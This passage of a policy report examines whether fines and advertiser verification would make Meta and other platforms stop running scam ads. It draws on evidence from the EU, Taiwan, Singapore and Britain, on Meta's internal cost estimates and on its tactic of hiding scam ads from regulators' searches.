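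A company that cared only about money would stop running scam ads if the expected fine were larger than what it earned from them. If *R* is the yearly revenue from the ads, *T* the number of years a fine covers and *F* the size of the fine, the company would stop when the chance of being fined exceeded *RT* ÷ *F*.

Suppose a fifth of the $7 billion, or $1.4 billion a year, comes from showing scam ads in the EU. This share is invented, because Meta does not publish one. Suppose also that Meta keeps all the revenue as profit, that one fine covers four years, and that Meta would avoid the fine by giving up the ads. Over those four years, the ads would earn Meta $5.6 billion before any fine. The maximum DSA fine for Meta is about $12 billion, so Meta would have a financial reason to give up the ads only if it saw at least a 47% chance of receiving that fine.

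The EU has never imposed a fine close to the maximum it could impose on a company of Meta's size. X paid €120 million, and Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, received a €200 million fine, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). The largest so far is the €550 million fine on AliExpress, another Chinese shopping platform, in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, put it at $629 million. None of these fines was for scam ads.

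The table converts the other fines at the same exchange rate and compares them with the assumed $1.4 billion a year.

| Fine | Amount | Time to earn it from EU scam ads | Chance needed to outweigh four years' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as X's | $137 million | 36 days | Never enough |
| Same as Temu's | $229 million | 60 days | Never enough |
| Poland's request | $286 million | 75 days | Never enough |
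| Same as AliExpress's | $629 million | 164 days | Never enough |
| Same share of turnover as AliExpress's | $0.9 billion | About 8 months | Never enough |
| DSA maximum | $12 billion | 8.6 years | 47% |

"Never enough" means that Meta would still make a net gain even if it were certain to be fined. The fifth row adjusts AliExpress's fine for Meta's size. The fine was about 0.46% of the €120 billion turnover that Eunews (2026) reported for AliExpress's parent company, Alibaba. The same share of Meta's turnover would be about $0.9 billion, close to the upper limit of what its staff expected.

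These assumptions probably make scam ads look more profitable than they are. Other advertisers would fill much of the space, and serving ads costs money. If Meta gained only half the revenue, a 23% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to offset that gain, but none of the smaller fines would be. The calculation also omits some costs, including lawsuits, penalties in other countries and lost trust among users.

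Later fines may also be larger. According to Eunews, the Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the law was fairly new. That argument will get weaker with time.

The orders that come with a fine can also change a company's behaviour. AliExpress had to submit a plan for complying with the law or risk further penalties, and in October the EU backed a similar plan from Temu. If a company doesn't comply, the DSA allows daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $27 million a day, seven times the $3.8 million a day it would earn from EU scam ads under these assumptions. The Commission would first have to issue a formal decision against Meta and then show that Meta had failed to obey it.

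Britain's higher maximum fine gives Meta little reason to act yet, because the duties on paid scam ads are not in force.

### Charging for each ad

Taiwan's threat to fine Meta for individual ads had a clearer effect. Reuters reported that regulators said they would fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would cost less than not complying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

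The Sunak ads brought in about $115 each. At $180,000 per fine, a regulator would need to catch only about one ad in 1,600 to cancel out the revenue from all of them. Taiwan's June 2025 fine was about $22,000 per case, which would cancel out the revenue if officials caught one ad in 190. A regulator can catch that many by checking a sample of ads, without proving that the platform's whole system is inadequate.

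Brzoska's proposed penalty of 150% of scam revenue would cancel out Meta's earnings from scams only if regulators identified at least two-thirds of that revenue. If they identified a third, Meta would pay back 50 cents of every dollar it earned from scams. Regulators would also depend on Meta for the figures, and Meta has declined to publish its revised estimate.

Making platforms repay victims could cost Meta more than any fine the EU has imposed. One internal analysis estimated that such rules in the EU and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, though Reuters does not give the period covered. The EU has since agreed on a repayment rule that would cost much less because it leaves out most celebrity investment scams.

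## Do checks on advertisers reduce scam ads, and what do they cost?

Meta verified its advertisers in Taiwan because the threatened fines would have exceeded its profit there. Britain's draft code, the EU's payment rules and the SCAM Act all rely on similar checks. The best evidence on how well these checks work comes from Britain, Taiwan and Singapore, where they began on known dates. Governments and platforms with a stake in the result did nearly all the measuring.

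### Four checks and how fraudsters get round them

A platform can check who an advertiser is, whether it may sell investments, what its ad contains and whose face appears in it.

An identity check compares the advertiser's details with an official document or business record. It mainly hurts fraudsters who open a new account whenever the platform bans the old one, because each new account then requires a new identity, not just a free email address. They can respond by using stolen identities, hijacking accounts that have already passed, or buying ads through an intermediary. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that fraudsters also used AI to forge documents, according to a Reuters investigation reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes. A registered company may also be little more than a name. Reuters found that the listed headquarters address of Beijing Tengze, once among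 Meta's 200 largest advertisers, did not exist.

Checking authorisation stops advertisers who give their real names but have no licence to sell investments. Scammers can get past this check by copying a licensed firm's details, and experts quoted by Singapore Law Watch warned that they may pose as a real company's representatives. Scammers can also present the ad as something other than finance, such as the news report Karen thought she was watching.

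Reviewing the ad itself can catch a fraud whoever placed it, unless cloaking hides the scam page from the reviewer. But the Reuters reporter whose experiment the judge cited in *Bouck* got past Meta's review without hiding anything. In November 2025, he rented accounts from three intermediaries for $30 or less each and told them he wanted to run banned ads. Within 20 minutes, Meta began approving his ads about earning 10% a week, and they reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's system blocked him from targeting the ads at Taiwan or Singapore, where advertisers had to verify their identities.

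Face matching is the check aimed most directly at deepfakes. It can work even when the fraudster has hijacked an account with a clean record. But it protects only the people on the platform's list, so a fraudster can impersonate someone who isn't on it.

### Google's rule for British financial advertisers

Google announced in *Further measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* that financial firms advertising to British users would have to show that the FCA had authorised them or that they qualified for an exemption. It planned to publish the rule on 30 August 2021 and start enforcing it a week later, according to Which?'s *Google tightens rules to stamp out scam ads* (2021). In a letter to Parliament, Google said it would look up each firm on the FCA's register and then issue a certificate. Authorised firms could also tell Google which other companies' websites they had approved.

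In *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK*, Google later reported a "pronounced decline" in reports of financial scam ads. It also extended the policy to ten more countries. The decline is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is Google's own account and "pronounced" could mean 30% or 90%. Google had also begun checking British advertisers' identities in January 2021, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Google updates the FCA on its scam ad crackdown* (2021), so the authorisation rule may not explain the whole decline.

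The rule also had gaps. MoneySavingExpert (2021), the consumer website Martin Lewis founded, noted that it did not cover ads for cryptocurrency or debt services, although Google checked these in other ways. Leaving out cryptocurrency was a serious gap because so many fake celebrity ads promote it. Google also had to recognise that an ad was financial before it could ask for a certificate.

Some fraudsters may have moved to social networks. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". Google's rule may have driven fraudsters away, but they may have preferred Meta even before 2021. Check My Ads, an American non-profit, argues that scam advertisers move between platforms because there is no standard verification process (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms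 to Curb Online Scams*, 2026).

### Taiwan after verification became compulsory

Taiwan has reported the largest falls in scam ads. Its digital ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of impersonation scam ads by 94% over the previous year. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister when the government drafted the law, also says impersonation scam ads fell by more than 94% within 12 months (Tang).

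These figures reflect much more than verification. Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's services, opened a website where people could report fraud, and set up partnerships with companies. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. At that rate, 71 of every 100 scam ads would remain, and Taiwan's other measures would have to stop 67 of them to reach a 96% fall. Verification may also become more effective over time as fraudsters run out of identities, which an immediate test wouldn't measure. But in September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still warning that fraudsters frequently switched accounts.

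The number of scam ads also depends heavily on who is counting. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports a count of nearly 59,000 on Facebook and Google between April 2023 and September 2024, or about 3,300 a month. Meta's 10.9 million removals in Taiwan average about 380,000 a month. Part of the difference is that Meta catches many ads before anyone sees them. Still, officials could find far fewer scam ads without knowing what had happened to the ads they don't count.

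Fraud reports are a better test because investment fraud can be compared with other scams. Verification became compulsory in January 2025. Between December 2024 and March 2025, investment fraud fell from 186 reported cases a day to 90, while other scams fell from 314 to 250, according to TVBS News (2025). If investment fraud had fallen only as fast as other scams, there would have been about 148 cases a day; the actual number was 39% lower. This suggests that something specific to investment fraud changed, though it could have been the 24-hour deadline for removing ads rather than verification. The figures come from the government's own anti-fraud centre and cover only three months.

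Many of the blocked ads kept running in other countries. Suppose a fraudster pays Meta $900 a day to advertise in Taiwan, Japan and Australia, and Meta spends $300 in each. If Meta blocks his ad in Taiwan because he has not verified his identity, it can spend $450 in each of the other two. Meta's staff reported in a March 2025 document that revenue from blocked Taiwanese ads had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that "this would go for harm as well". Taiwan's figures therefore overstate how much verification reduced fraud worldwide.

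### Singapore's partial and full verification

For six months in 2024, Singapore let Meta choose which Facebook advertisers and Marketplace sellers to verify. Scams on Marketplace fell by about 55%, according to The Star's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June* (2025), but scam reports linked to Facebook ads rose by 12%, according to Marketing-Interactive. In March 2025, the government therefore told Meta to verify every Facebook advertiser by the end of June. Ad scams might have risen even more without the selective checks, but Meta had evidently missed too many dangerous advertisers.

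Full verification seems to have worked better. In the first half of 2026, police recorded 35.9% fewer scam cases that began on Facebook than a year earlier, when most advertisers still had time to comply. Cases that began on TikTok, which did not yet have to verify all its advertisers, fell by 16.2%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Facebook's total was about 24% lower than if it had fallen at TikTok's rate. That difference is close to the upper end of Meta's own estimate. The comparison is rough because these cases include scams that began with unpaid posts, and because Facebook also had to introduce face matching in the same period.

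Investment scam cases from all sources fell by 16.2%, but the money lost fell by only 5.1%, to S$169.8 million, because the average loss rose from about S$66,500 to S$75,300.

Cases on Carousell, an online marketplace, rose by 227, or 17.1%. A boom in fake sales of Pokémon cards is a more likely explanation than fraudsters moving from Facebook. Those cases rose by 326 across all platforms, more than Carousell's total increase.

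There is clearer evidence that fraudsters adapted to face matching. After Singapore's September 2025 order, police saw fewer Facebook scams impersonating the senior officials it covered, but scammers switched to other people, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). In January 2026, the police extended the order to more officials, others at high risk of impersonation and, by the end of June, notable Facebook users. By August, the police were describing ads that offered free investment tips and impersonated the National University of Singapore and the trading platform Moomoo, which have no faces to match.

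Singapore will add an authorisation check. By 31 January 2027, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must verify advertisers against government records and block financial ads from unlicensed firms, Chee (2026) reported. An unlicensed advertiser can still run financial ads if a licensed firm has authorised it, according to Finance Magnates' *Singapore Orders Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to Block Unauthorized Financial Ads*. The free-tips ads will be hard to catch, because the platforms will have to recognise an offer of lessons as the start of an investment sale.

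### What Meta expected verification to cost

Meta's staff thought the company could introduce universal advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks. Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that they estimated it would cost about $2 billion to implement and up to 4.8% of total revenue in lost ads. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue, 4.8% is $7.9 billion, slightly more than the $7 billion a year that staff thought the company earned from higher-risk scam ads.

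Meta also asked a company that verifies advertisers for Google about its prices. The company quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Meta told Reuters that it had turned the company down because its process took too long. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks. Meta reported about 10 million active advertisers in 2020, so the $2 billion estimate probably covers much more than one check per advertiser.

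Managers at Meta also feared that fewer businesses would buy its verification badge if everybody had to be verified. The badge comes with extra support and costs up to $349.99 a month.

Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025 but cancelled the plan. It adopted a "reactive only" approach, accepting universal verification only where the law required it. An internal "playbook" advised staff to offer regulators a voluntary scheme a year before any expected law and ask for time to try it. After six months, Meta would verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If a law came anyway, the playbook advised staff to ask for an extension.

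Meta also made scam ads harder for regulators to find. In Japan, officials were searching its public Ad Library to see how many scams it was running. Meta staff worked out which celebrity names and keywords people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They said they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually, their searches turned up no fraudulent ads for four days in a row. Japan did not make advertiser verification compulsory. Meta also used the tactic in other countries.

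Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the ads from its services as well as from the library. That is a fair point about those ads, but it doesn't make the search results representative. Suppose Meta is running 1,000 scam ads, and regulators' usual searches find 50. Deleting those 50 reduces the total by 5%, but regulators who repeat their searches will find none. Journalists and researchers also rely on the library, so a fall in the number of scams they find there may not mean users see fewer.

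Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside other, more effective tools. Meta's 29% estimate supports his view that verification alone is not enough, but a cut of that size would still be worthwhile.

### Meta's target for the end of 2026

Meta (2026) now wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% in March. The Media Leader reported that their share was 55% in 2024. Meta says it will extend verification to the riskiest types of advertising and leave out low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. When asked why the target was not 100%, Meta said verification worked best as part of a "risk-based approach", according to The Record.

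Meta could verify the advertisers behind 90% of its revenue and still miss many small fraudsters. The remaining tenth is about $20 billion a year, nearly three times its estimate of revenue from higher-risk scam ads, so Meta could meet the target without verifying any of the advertisers behind those ads. It could also leave a large share of its advertisers unchecked. In November 2026, a Meta policy director, Sezen Yeşil, said that half of its advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026).

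The plan's success depends on how well Meta can tell which advertisers are risky. Reports of ad scams in Singapore rose despite Meta's selective checks there. Even so, Meta again chose to verify only advertisers that met its risk criteria in Thailand, as Hyde-Carter (2025) announced in *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*. Meta has said it sees signs that verification is working, but PPC Land noted that Meta gave no figures.

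### Could platforms clear ads as television does?

In British television, someone checks the evidence for each ad before it airs. Platforms could do the same for some ads but probably not all. Meta runs millions of ads a day. Suppose a platform receives one million new ads each day, and a reviewer on £15 an hour spends twenty minutes on each. The table shows the cost of having people check different shares of these ads. The shares are invented, and the costs include only reviewers' pay.

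| Ads that a person must clear | Ads a day | Reviewers needed each day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ad | 1,000,000 | 41,667 | £1.8 billion |
| Financial ads (3%) | 30,000 | 1,250 | £55 million |
| Financial ads with a famous face (0.1%) | 1,000 | 42 | £1.8 million |

Twenty minutes may be enough to look up a firm on a register, but not for all the checks a television clearance service makes, such as asking for evidence and confirming an endorsement. If each ad took two hours, clearing every ad would cost about £11 billion a year. Clearing only financial ads that show famous people would cost £11 million, which a large platform could easily afford.

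For this small group, the platform could ask for proof of the celebrity's consent, as British broadcasters do, so it would not have to recognise deepfakes. Honest advertisers would have to wait, but banks rarely need a new celebrity ad to run within the hour.

Software would still have to find the ads that needed clearing. If it recognised 90% of the famous faces and 80% of the investment offers, and the two kinds of error were independent, it would detect both in only 72% of fake celebrity investment ads and send those to a reviewer. The rest would get only the ordinary review. Fraudsters would also learn to leave out the celebrity, or to avoid mentioning an investment until they had the victim on the phone.

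Online ads can also change after approval. A television station broadcasts the film that Clearcast approved, but a fraudster can get an honest website approved and replace it an hour later. To catch this, the platform would have to keep checking the linked page from internet addresses that the fraudster could not recognise as the platform's.

Reviewers may also miss scam ads made with tools such as Dynamic Creative, which can turn 14 parts into 120 versions of an ad. A reviewer would probably check the parts separately, but a harmless photograph of Martin Lewis can become a false endorsement when the software puts it beside the wrong headline. The reviewer would need to see at least each pairing of photograph and headline, or the platform could stop the software from mixing parts in these ads.

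### The burden on small advertisers

An authorisation check would add little work for an honest investment firm, because the firm should already be on a regulator's register. Identity checks affect every advertiser, including someone who places a single ad to sell cakes. Meta told advertisers in Singapore that they might have to supply business documents (*All advertisers delivering ads to audiences in Singapore required to complete verification*, 2025), and a new sole trader may not have many.

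The cost matters most to the smallest advertisers. If Meta passed a $20 fee on to advertisers, a bakery that spent $50 on its only ad would pay 40% more, while a shop that spent $5,000 would pay 0.4% more. Meta could instead pay the fee itself for small businesses.

Meta's figures suggest that verification would not drive away most honest spending. Unverified advertisers brought in 45% of its revenue in 2024, and Meta expected to lose at most 4.8% of total revenue by blocking those who remained unverified. That is about 11% of what unverified advertisers spent, and some of it came from scams. The share of honest advertisers lost could be higher than the share of spending, because many tiny businesses could stop advertising with little effect on Meta's revenue.

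In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that about seven in ten new advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or products it considered poor. The last category may include many honest businesses with poor products, so the figure does not show that most new advertisers are fraudsters. But it does support checking new advertisers before they can reach a large audience.

Exempting small, low-risk businesses would spare a bakery from the checks, but a fraudster could avoid them by posing as one. A spending limit alone would not prevent this, because the buyers of the Sunak ads spent an average of only about £172 per Facebook page. A safer exemption would also restrict what unverified advertisers could do, for example by letting them advertise only in their own town and barring them from running investment offers or using images of celebrities.
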